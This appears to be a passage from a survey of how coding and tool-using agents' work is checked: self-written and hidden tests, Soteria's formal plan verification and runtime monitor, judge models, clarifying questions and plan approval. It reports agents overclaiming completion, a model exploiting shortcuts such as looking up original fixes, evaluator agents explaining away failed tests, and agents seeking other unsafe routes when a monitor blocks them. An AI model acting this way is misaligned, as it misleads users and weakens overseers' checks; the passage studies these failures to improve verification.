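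The direction of the errors fits that explanation better than it fits simple carelessness. An agent that had just lost track of its work should sometimes report less than it did. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where models had to build other agents, all nine unsupported reports in one part of the study were claims of completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. Thirty reports are a small sample, but they suggest that a reviewer can believe an agent when it says a step is unfinished and should look for other evidence when it says everything is done.

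## Tests, formal verifiers and other models as outside checks

A test runs the code and compares the result with an expected value, so its evidence doesn't depend on the agent's report. But the expected value is an independent standard only if someone other than the agent chose it, and coding agents often choose it themselves.

### Tests that agents write for their own code

Suppose the meme site's code rounds the number of pages down, and the agent writes a test for a site with 47 memes. If the agent works out the number of pages from the developer's request, it will expect three, and the test will fail, as it should. If it gets the number from its own code, it will expect two, and the test will pass.

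In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much worse a model's tests are when it has seen the code being tested. They had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, write programs for short exercises, and kept programs with faults that were fairly hard to expose. The models then wrote tests for these programs. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone.

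Giving a model the description along with the code improved fault detection by only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone, so the models seem to have taken their expected values mainly from the code. When Haiku was given the code and had to question its own tests, it wrote 78% more tests than it did from the description alone, but they caught fewer faults.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a model that wrote a test requiring the answer "false" when it was given a faulty function, and "true" when it was given the corrected one. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, can't distinguish these two tests. As *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out, a wrong test passes on the faulty code and covers it, so anyone who scores tests by whether they pass and how much code they cover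 rewards the mistake.

Writing tests from the description stops a model from copying the code's errors into them, but in one study the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had selected difficult faults, so this isn't a general failure rate.

It is also unclear how much agents' own tests improve their work. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, ran four models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They told two of the models to write new test files and the other two, which normally wrote many, to write none.

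| Model | Added instruction | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but both models that stopped writing tests did slightly worse. The confidence interval for Kimi runs from 6.4 points worse to 1.2 points better, so a modest benefit from writing tests is quite possible. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code, which may be why the effect was so much smaller than in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where GPT-5 mini did much worse when its plan left out validation altogether.

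Many of these "tests" didn't check anything. In a typical task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that printed a value and five that compared a value with an expected one. Printing is a useful way to see what code does, but the agent then has to notice for itself if a value is wrong.

### A tester who hasn't seen the code

An agent can have a separate session write the tests from the specification. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tried this on three small services. The builder's programs were correct, so Sion and April planted 46 faults and compared how many each set of tests caught. The tests from a verifier working in a fresh context caught significantly more than the builder's own. The builder had understood the specification but tested only the behavior it had in mind.

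A verifier using another company's model found no more faults than that, although Lu and colleagues found that models generally gain most from a checker in an unrelated family. This may be because the builder had read the specification correctly. A different model helps most when a checker from the builder's own family would share the builder's misreading.

Sion and April recommend that the verifier write and freeze its first tests before it sees the program. If the program fails, the builder should receive an input that exposes the problem but not the tests, so that it can't tailor its code to them. In their study, the verifier occasionally wrote a test that required incorrect behavior.

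A failed test shows only that the code and the test disagree. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) has a model sort such failures by cause. The test may be based on a misreading of the specification, the specification may be vague or contradictory, or something in the test environment may have broken. If the specification is vague, only its owner can settle what it means, and changing the code until the test passes would hide the question from them.

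### Tests that were there before the agent

People wrote a project's existing tests before the agent started, so both the standard and the evidence are independent of the agent's plan. These tests describe what the software should keep doing. For the meme site, they could reveal that the new page links broke the search box, but not that the developer wanted numbered pages.

Running all of a project's existing tests isn't necessarily best for an agent fixing a bug. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) describes a method for choosing a small set of existing tests relevant to the reported bug. Giving that set to two agents, SWE-agent and Trae-agent, raised the share of bugs they fixed by 8.0% to 9.4%.

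### Tests that the agent never sees

Hidden tests by other people are the strictest of the three kinds because the agent can't copy its own errors into them or write code just to pass them. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used such tests to study what happens to uncaught mistakes. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent gets each request in a new conversation and builds on the code left after the earlier ones. After each request, a separate program runs tests that the project's developers wrote for the same changes, but the agent never learns the result.

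The ten agents completed about 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of the chains. Small error rates add up over 20 requests. If each request independently had a 5% chance of introducing a mistake, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of chains would have none. The requests weren't independent, though, because those that had to build on a broken project failed about twice as often as those that started from a sound one.

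The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When agent-written code had passed hidden tests, agents building on it did nearly as well as agents building on the developers' code, with a difference of at most four points for every model.

In another version, after each failed request, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it got one chance to repair the work. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains for individual models ranging from 1 to 22 percentage points. The agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes, or between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. Some repairs did damage, and the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke rose by 3 to 9 points.

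Hidden tests can expose execution slips, flawed plans and misread goals if they cover the relevant behavior. Specification errors are harder to catch, because a developer may repeat the error in the test. These errors rarely arise in BOBA, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the requests from the developers' tests and the researchers rewrote requests that left out something the tests required. Someone also has to write the tests, and most people asking an agent for a small change don't have any ready.

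### Proving that a plan follows the rules

Code has to be written before it can be tested. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines a plan before the agent acts. It is meant for agents that use tools with real consequences, such as an airline's customer service agent.

Soteria starts from two kinds of written rule. A tool contract sets a precondition for the tool's inputs and a postcondition for its output. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid card, and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy specification covers the calls in a run as a whole. For example, the airline's agent must check that a passenger hasn't already flown part of a trip before it cancels the reservation:

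∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

In words, for every call c that cancels a reservation, an earlier call c′ checked the same reservation and confirmed that no flights had been flown.

For each task, the agent writes its plan in a small programming language, as states connected by tool calls, with conditions called guards that decide which branch to take. In the paper's example, a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. The agent's plan looks up the reservation and calculates the hours since booking. It cancels the reservation if that number is 24 or less and declines otherwise, but it never checks whether any of the flights have already been flown.

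Soteria turns the plan into proof obligations, which are statements that must be true if the plan is sound, and passes them to Dafny, an automated verifier. For each state s, it keeps a formula Σ(s) that collects everything known on arrival there from earlier guards and postconditions. It then checks three things:

- **Contracts.** Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P. When the plan calls a tool under guard g, the known facts must guarantee the tool's precondition P.
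- **Progress.** Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. At least one of the guards leading out of a state must hold, so that the plan can't get stuck. Here the guards are "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours", so one always does. Each state must also be reachable.
- **Policies.** Every path to an end state must satisfy every policy. To check this, Soteria adds a log of the calls on each path and a record of where each value came from. The record lets it reject a plan that makes up a refund amount instead of taking it from the reservation.

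The plan for RES123 passes the progress check but fails the policy check. On the path that cancels the reservation, the log contains no check for flown flights, so the earlier call c′ doesn't exist. Dafny reports the failure before any tool has run, and the agent revises the plan. The agent can retry up to eight times. If no version passes every check, Soteria continues with the one that passed the most checks and warns the agent about the rest.

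A monitor then enforces the rules while the agent works. Before each tool call, the monitor checks whether adding that call to the record of earlier calls would break a rule, and blocks the call if it would. The agent doesn't have to follow the plan exactly, but if the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows which steps are still open. After each call, the monitor checks the tool's output against the call's postcondition.

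In this design, people set the rules and a program checks the agent's plan against them. The program can therefore catch a flawed plan that the agent judges correct, as long as the flaw breaks a written rule. It doesn't check whether the agent understood the goal, so if a customer asks to move a flight and the agent misreads this as a request to cancel it, a plan that makes every required check before cancelling will pass.

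### How well Soteria worked

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, covering airline tasks, shop tasks, and file and document tasks from Toolathlon. The table shows the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, as percentages of tasks. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the ordinary agent and three other methods of enforcing rules.

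| Tasks | Ordinary agent, completed | Ordinary agent, completed without breaking a rule | Best alternative, completed without breaking a rule | Soteria |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Shop | 53.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

With Soteria, no run broke a rule, whichever model it used. This follows from the design, because the monitor blocks calls that would break the same rules the researchers used for scoring. The higher completion rates for the airline and the shop are more impressive, since a system could avoid violations by refusing to act.

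The paper concludes that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off", but its Toolathlon results don't support this. Ignoring rule violations, the ordinary agent completed more Toolathlon tasks than Soteria. One Toolathlon rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Someone who only wants a correct file might reasonably prefer the agent that sometimes skips this step.

Verifying the plan alone improved rule compliance only modestly. In airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, 74% of runs obeyed every rule when the plan was unverified, and 80% did when Soteria verified it. Adding the monitor raised this to 100%. For Gemini 3 Flash, verification raised the figure only from 54% to 56%. When GPT-5.4 mini built its plans from ready-made, verified parts, 65 of 68 plans passed, but a fifth of its runs still broke a rule without the monitor. In those runs, the agent had presumably departed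 from a sound plan, which no proof about the plan can prevent.

### Who writes the rules, and what if they are wrong

A model drafts Soteria's contracts and policies from the company's documents. The researchers then checked the drafts by hand, going through each policy clause by clause and writing the missing rules. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. When they audited the results, they still found wrong or missing rules and had to correct them.

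Soteria can detect when a tool's output contradicts its contract. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, the monitor stops the run because proofs based on that contract can no longer be trusted. A wrong policy causes no such contradiction. A longer version of the example plan also allows cancellation after 24 hours for business-class passengers and for insured passengers who are ill or affected by bad weather. If the person checking the rules kept only the 24-hour limit, Dafny would reject correct plans and the monitor would stop the agent from helping those customers. If a rule is missing, plans that should fail will pass, and the compliance score will still be 100%.

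Relying entirely on a model to translate ordinary language into a formal language would be risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in agents, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

The review also describes a "verifier tax". In one study of customer service agents, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents responded by looking for other unsafe routes. As a result, in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Soteria may avoid much of this by giving a blocked agent a verified plan to return to, though nobody has compared it with the monitor on the same tasks with the same models. Evidence in this field is generally thin. Dantas and colleagues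 gave the lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims they assessed, each of which rests on one or two studies.

### Judges that look for the first mistake

Most tasks have neither hidden tests nor formal rules, but a second model can always read the record of the agent's work. A different model then does the checking, but it still relies on that record as evidence and judges the work by its own interpretation of the task.

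Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges on the runs in which people had already marked the first mistake. An agent has to locate that mistake to know how far to go back. In software repair, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the right step in 26.8% of the faulty runs. In terminal work, GPT-5.5 did best with 32.3%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the faulty runs of each kind. The judges did better on the much shorter biology runs, where GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63% of the time.

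Rahman and colleagues also measured how well judges decide whether a run contains a mistake at all, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. The best judges scored only slightly higher than a judge that called every run faulty would. The best F1 was 70% in software repair and 88% in terminal work, while calling every run faulty would score about 68% and 86%, because so many of the runs contained mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the faulty runs.

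Newer models still seem to have this problem. Cuadron and Gupta asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did far better at checking work reports in a study by Yang and colleagues, but there it could look up each claim in the record. To judge whether code is correct, a model has to work out what the code does in cases nobody has tried.

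Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, specifically to find mistakes. It has 4 billion parameters and learned from about 1,900 runs with labels for every step. Most steps in a run are correct, so a model could score well by approving everything. To prevent this, the researchers based most of the reward for a faulty run on a product:

step score = share of correct steps approved × share of incorrect steps flagged

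Approving everything makes the second share zero, and flagging everything makes the first share zero, so both strategies get a step score of zero. Averaging the shares would have given each strategy half marks. The trained model located mistakes better than the much larger judges did, including in the biology runs, although it was not trained on biology.

### Choosing among several attempts

A judge can also improve results without explaining what went wrong. An agent attempts the same task several times, the judge scores each attempt, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when different models chose from the same sets of attempts, about five per task on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench Verified.

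| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash chooses | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Scout chooses | 90.2 | 78.0 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large, but it amounts to only seven or eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The gain on SWE-bench is small. Another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8% of the SWE-bench tasks in one attempt, only 1.2 points less than Scout's selection.

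Selection can't create a correct answer. Its success rate is a product of two chances:

success = chance that at least one attempt is right × chance that the judge then picks a right one

Suppose an agent misreads the request in 10% of tasks, in the same way on every attempt, and succeeds in 90% of its attempts at the others. With one attempt per task, its success rate is 81%. With five attempts and a judge that always picks a successful one if there is one, the rate rises to almost 90%, and more attempts can't raise it above that. If the agent always takes "paginate" to mean infinite scroll, every attempt the judge can choose from will use infinite scroll. Choosing among attempts works best for mistakes that happen in some attempts and not in others.

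BOBA shows that real agents' repeated attempts are far from independent. If every chain had an independent 51% chance of success on each try, at least one of eight tries would succeed for 99.7% of chains. In practice, at least one succeeded for only 71%, because the same agent failed some chains repeatedly. Even a perfect judge choosing among the eight attempts would therefore have succeeded on only 71% of chains. Each attempt must also run on a separate copy of the project, so choosing the best of several attempts doesn't work for actions with effects outside the copy, such as refunding a customer.

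### Tests, rubrics, agents and users compared

*The Verification Horizon*, a paper by the team that develops the Qwen models (Qwen Team, 2026), compares four ways to judge a coding agent's work. It considers whether each is practical to use at scale, reflects what the user wants, and still works when a model is being optimized to score well. The researchers used these checks mainly to train models. Weak checks show up quickly in training because training reinforces whatever behavior earns a reward.

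Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a narrow part of what a user wants. They also check only the finished code, not how the agent produced it. After training with tests alone, a Qwen model passed 28.6% of tasks on three benchmarks while using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix, and 40.2% without one. When the researchers also penalised shortcuts during training, it passed 0.6% with a suspicious shortcut and 60.5% without one. They used the same monitor to set the penalties and to count the shortcuts, so both could have missed a new kind of shortcut.

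Rubrics (lists of criteria for a model to apply) can cover things that tests can't, such as the look of a web page. With about 26 criteria per task, two judge models ranked eight web-building models in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is the same order). But the judges agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, presumably with ties as a third possible verdict. A rubric may show which model builds better pages on average without showing whether a particular page is good. Judges that read the code and looked at screenshots also gave higher scores to longer code, so models in training learned to write more of it. A judge that clicked through the running page didn't have this problem.

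Researchers used an agent to evaluate whole projects built from a written description, and compared its scores with the results of the original projects' tests. At first, the agent picked the best of up to four versions of a project 57.9% of the time. It often read the code without running it, and later versions of the evaluator sometimes fixed a bug before grading the work or explained away a failed test. Instructions against these habits raised the figure to 67.4%. Adding more rules lowered it to 59.6%, so a longer checklist can make an evaluator worse.

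The paper treats users as the most faithful judges because they know what they meant. The team used a model to classify engineers' replies to a coding assistant across more than half a million exchanges. Excluding initial requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Of the complaints, 21.1% were about misunderstandings. One model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified when trained on this feedback, compared with 54.2% when trained in the ordinary way on the same conversations. However, users could complain only after the agent had built something, and a user who moves on to the next request may not have noticed a problem yet.

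## Questions, plan approval and acceptance by the people who set the task

A user who complains about finished work could often have prevented the problem by answering a question or reading the plan earlier. Only the user can supply some facts about the goal, such as whether they want numbered pages, unless somebody has written them down.

Other facts exist in an organisation but not where an agent will find them. For *Waypoint* (2026), Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review agents' plans. One said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A second described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

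People also start to want some things only after the work has begun. The developer may use the numbered pages and only then realize that they would like to send a friend a link to page 3.

An agent has three main opportunities to get such facts from the person:

| Point of contact | What the person responds to | What it can bring out | Work lost if the agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question before planning | A choice the agent has noticed | A fact the agent knows it lacks | Almost none |
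| Approval of the plan | The proposed steps | A misreading that the plan spells out | The planning |
| Acceptance of the result | Something they can use | Visible misreadings and new wants | Possibly all of it |

### Agents that guess instead of asking

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested how well coding agents ask about unclear requests. They had GPT-4o make each of 750 programming exercises ambiguous in three ways: by removing the goal, removing a necessary condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. For example, a request to add up the even numbers in a list became a request to "process" the list.

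They found three types of failure. An agent may silently assume the most likely meaning and write code for it. It may ask a generic question, such as "Can you provide more details?", which gives the user nothing specific to answer. Or it may invent a constraint, for instance by saying it will assume the data is sorted.

One request was to "organize" a list of items by their ID. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and how to handle the ID, and took three turns to get to the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order without asking, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. That seems harsh, because the original exercise said to sort by ID without giving a direction. Ascending order is the usual default, so a sensible programmer might have done the same and mentioned it.

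GPT-4o passed 8.94% of the tasks when it worked from the ambiguous requests alone and 89.02% when it had the missing information. This gap is the most that asking questions could gain, and it is unusually wide because reviewers checked that each request was unsolvable without assumptions. Every agent had instructions to ask instead of guessing, but their questions recovered between 38.5% (CodeLlama) and 95.1% (GPT-5 Coder) of the missing conditions. Aider, a coding agent that also runs on GPT-5, recovered only 39.6%, so the harness seems to matter as well as the model.

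Agents ask users much less when asking is only one of several possible next steps, as Wang, Hu and colleagues found in *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026). Nine models built websites for four kinds of simulated user: those who left out details, rambled, described the site through moods and metaphors, or made contradictory demands. At each step the agent could ask the user a question, write code, inspect the site in a browser or submit it. The models asked between 0.01 and 0.94 times per task on average. They usually understood the general intent but treated incomplete requests as complete and started building.

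Qwen3.6-Plus did best, meeting 38.8% of the requirements (weighted by difficulty). It met 53.7% for the rambling user, whose messages mixed the requirements with a lot of irrelevant chatter, but only 26.5% for the user who left out details. It could have asked for those details, but it asked only about once per hundred tasks.

Comparing the models doesn't show that asking helps, though. GPT-4.1-mini asked most often but met only 29.4% of the requirements, probably because it is worse at building websites. A fairer test gives the same model the same task with and without answers to its questions.

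### How much answers improve the work

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran that test on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each problem report, leaving out details such as error messages. It also played a user who had the full report and answered questions from it. Each coding model worked from the short report alone, from the short report plus a conversation with this user, or from the full report.

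When the models had to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more problems than with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 made the best use of the answers, reaching 89% of the performance it achieved when given the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its full-report performance.

The researchers then let the models decide whether to ask questions, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged asking. They counted a question as needless if the model had the full report, and as missing if the model had the short report and didn't ask.

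| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Weak | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Weak | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Strong | 0% | 100% |

Encouraging Sonnet 3.5 to ask questions made it miss fewer necessary ones but ask many more needless ones. Sonnet 4 improved on both counts, so this trade-off isn't inevitable for better models. The Sonnet models also tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. All these models are now old, but the test still isn't trivial, because an agent has to recognise that something is missing from a report that reads well.

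The agent also has to ask about the right thing. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, Clariti, to write questions, and passed the answers to a separate coding agent. They compared Clariti with other sources of questions on 250 shortened problem reports.

| Source of questions | Questions per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
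| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Clariti | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, but with the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The answers to Clariti's questions recovered three quarters of the drop in success caused by the missing information. GPT-5's questions did almost as well (a difference of three problems out of 250), but a user would have had to deal with five questions instead of three. As the number of questions rose, success levelled off and a smaller share of the questions had answers.

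Even with Clariti, only 37% of the questions asked for something that was missing from the short report and present in the full one. The others asked for facts that the user had already given or probably didn't know. Users can copy an error message into a reply, but few could say in what order a program's internal components run.

A version of Clariti trained without a reward for answerable questions solved only 24.4% of the problems. The researchers argue that this is because unanswerable questions actively do harm. That is doubtful, because this version's questions were only slightly less answerable than the full version's (34% against 37%), and GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable but led to a solve rate of 29.6%.

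These gains may be smaller when an agent has misread the goal. Among the missing details, error messages were most closely associated with success, ahead of descriptions of what the software should do, although this ranking is uncertain. So the experiment is better evidence that answers help an agent find a bug than that they help it understand what somebody wants. The simulated users also replied instantly and never lost patience, so neither study measured how much of a burden questions are for the person answering them.

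### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a question takes a minute of the developer's time, there is a one-in-five chance that the agent has misread the request, and correcting a misreading takes an hour. Without the question, the expected rework is 60 ÷ 5 = 12 minutes. If the question always removes the error, asking it saves 11 minutes on average.

Real questions work only some of the time. If a question removes the error with probability *q*, then:

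average saving in minutes = 12*q* − 1

This is zero when *q* is 1/12, so asking saves time on average if the question works more than one time in twelve. If it works one time in three, the average saving is three minutes.

The result depends heavily on how much of the developer's time a question takes. If the interruption also makes the developer lose 15 minutes of concentration, the question takes 16 minutes in all, and even a perfect one takes four minutes more than it saves. The result also depends on how likely the misreading is. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected rework is only 36 seconds, which doesn't justify a one-minute question. An agent should therefore save its questions for choices that it could easily get wrong and that would take a long time to fix. Asking them all in one message also reduces interruptions.

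In practice, agents rarely ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. Claude Code stopped to ask in about 3% of turns. Most turns probably needed no question, so this isn't a failure rate, but users interrupted or objected on about half of all turns.

An agent also has to notice that it has a choice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a review procedure in which the agent asks about an unresolved choice with important consequences before doing any work that depends on it. If the agent takes it for granted that "paginate" means infinite scroll, it sees no choice to ask about, and the procedure doesn't help. The developer could still spot the misreading in the plan.

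### What a reader can see in a plan

A developer who wants numbered pages can immediately spot the mistake if the plan is to "load 20 more memes when the visitor reaches the bottom", but not if it is to "implement pagination". Even a detailed plan usually leaves out the agent's guesses about the code and any constraint the agent failed to discover. A reader also can't tell whether the agent will follow the plan.

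The person approving a plan also has to read it. Six of the ten practitioners that Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One of them later realised that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another said repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

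*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured whether people can tell flawed plans from sound ones. In the study, 248 people used an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent's plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. About half could edit the plans first, and the table shows the answers of the 127 who could not. The last column gives the success rate when users had no part in planning or execution.

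| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted it | Success without user involvement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of people trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the sound ones, so their approval gave almost no information about whether a plan was good.

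In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but most people still trusted the plan, and the agent missed a transaction every time. Trusting the credit card plan was more reasonable than the label "flawed" suggests, because the agent usually got the right result anyway. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have seen in the plan.

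Letting people edit the plans raised success on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But on the alarm task, where the plan was already right, their edits lowered success from 95% to 75% when the agent then worked without their help.

This experiment probably underestimates how well people would catch a misread goal. The participants were paid to carry out tasks that someone else had written, so they couldn't object that the plan wasn't what they had meant. A developer reading a plan for their own website can make that objection. Developers do stop agents at this point. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, handing over a finished plan made up 0.1% of agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted, partly because the agent pauses there for approval. Plans from current models should contain fewer flaws than GPT-3.5's, though the remaining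 flaws may be harder to spot.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes two known tendencies that make approval less reliable. People who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention, and they agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The second tendency is a reason for the agent to ask before it plans. If it asks "Numbered pages or infinite scroll?", the developer has to choose, but if it presents a well-written plan for infinite scroll, the developer is more likely to go along with it.

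A better layout may help people review plans. Felder and colleagues built a system that lists a plan's assumptions and decisions separately, so that a developer can challenge each one and add acceptance criteria. These criteria come from the person who knows the goal, not the planner. Sixteen developers tried the system and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With the new system, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They also felt more in control, but took longer.

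In the earlier example, where the expected rework is 12 minutes, a five-minute review must catch five in twelve misreadings to save as much time as it takes. A one-minute look at the decisions most likely to be wrong needs to catch only one in twelve, which is a reason to put those decisions at the top of the plan.

### What people reject and what they miss

Developers who don't read plans closely often say they will check the result instead. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, users interrupted Claude Code on 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Some of these corrections supplied information that the request had left out, so the agent wasn't always at fault. But users supplied it only after the agent had produced a result, and most of the resolved failures in Tang and colleagues' study similarly needed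 the developer's correction.

Only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in the code that developers committed to the project's history. Developers left out most of the rest. The share was 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April 2026. It's unclear how much of the rise reflects better agents, because the later release also covers many more projects and a different mix of agents. Both figures are probably too high, because sessions that developers abandoned altogether aren't in the data.

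Developers can also keep code because they haven't looked at it closely. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of its lines, compared with 55.9% where they shared the writing. Yet the commits from those sessions introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have kept more of the code because they scrutinized it less.

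Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check an agent's code. Thirty-six participants worked on Python tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes introduced one that made them fail. Participants readily noticed the defects that made checks fail, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks, never produced evidence that would expose the defect, or misinterpreted such evidence when they had it.

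On the meme site, a developer who looks for page 2 and finds infinite scroll will notice at once that the agent misread the goal. If the site has numbered pages but the code rounds the page count down, the developer may click both links and accept the work without realising that seven memes are missing. A plan check could catch the rounding error but would pass the infinite scroll, so acceptance and the plan check can each find an error that the other tends to miss.

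### Wants that appear only in use

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors in the record of the agent's steps, and their criteria for a correct result changed as they reviewed the work.

Suppose the agent builds exactly the numbered pages the developer asked for. After a day, the developer notices that each new meme pushes an older one onto the next page, so visitors who click through see some memes twice. The agent read the request correctly, and the request matched what the developer wanted at the time, but the developer had never thought about new memes arriving while someone was browsing. The agent could have asked, but the developer might not have known which behavior they preferred until they saw one.

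When people use a result, they find that they want things they hadn't asked for, because they see details they would never have thought to list. A late discovery is usually fine for a website, because the agent can change the pages the same afternoon. It is too late if the agent has already emailed every customer or deleted the only copy of a file.

It was therefore reasonable for the practitioners to accept plans when they could reverse the work. It would not have been reasonable in the login session described earlier, where the agent's changes destroyed existing users' data. If a misreading loses 100 hours instead of one, a one-in-five chance of it means an expected loss of 20 hours. A five-minute review is then worthwhile if it catches more than one misreading in 240.

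The agent should ask for approval immediately before any irreversible action and describe the action's effect. A developer could easily approve "update the login settings" without thinking, so the agent should ask to "delete all 3,000 existing accounts" instead. The agent can also build the new login on a copy of the site with invented accounts, so the developer can try it and find out what their original request left out before any real account is at risk.
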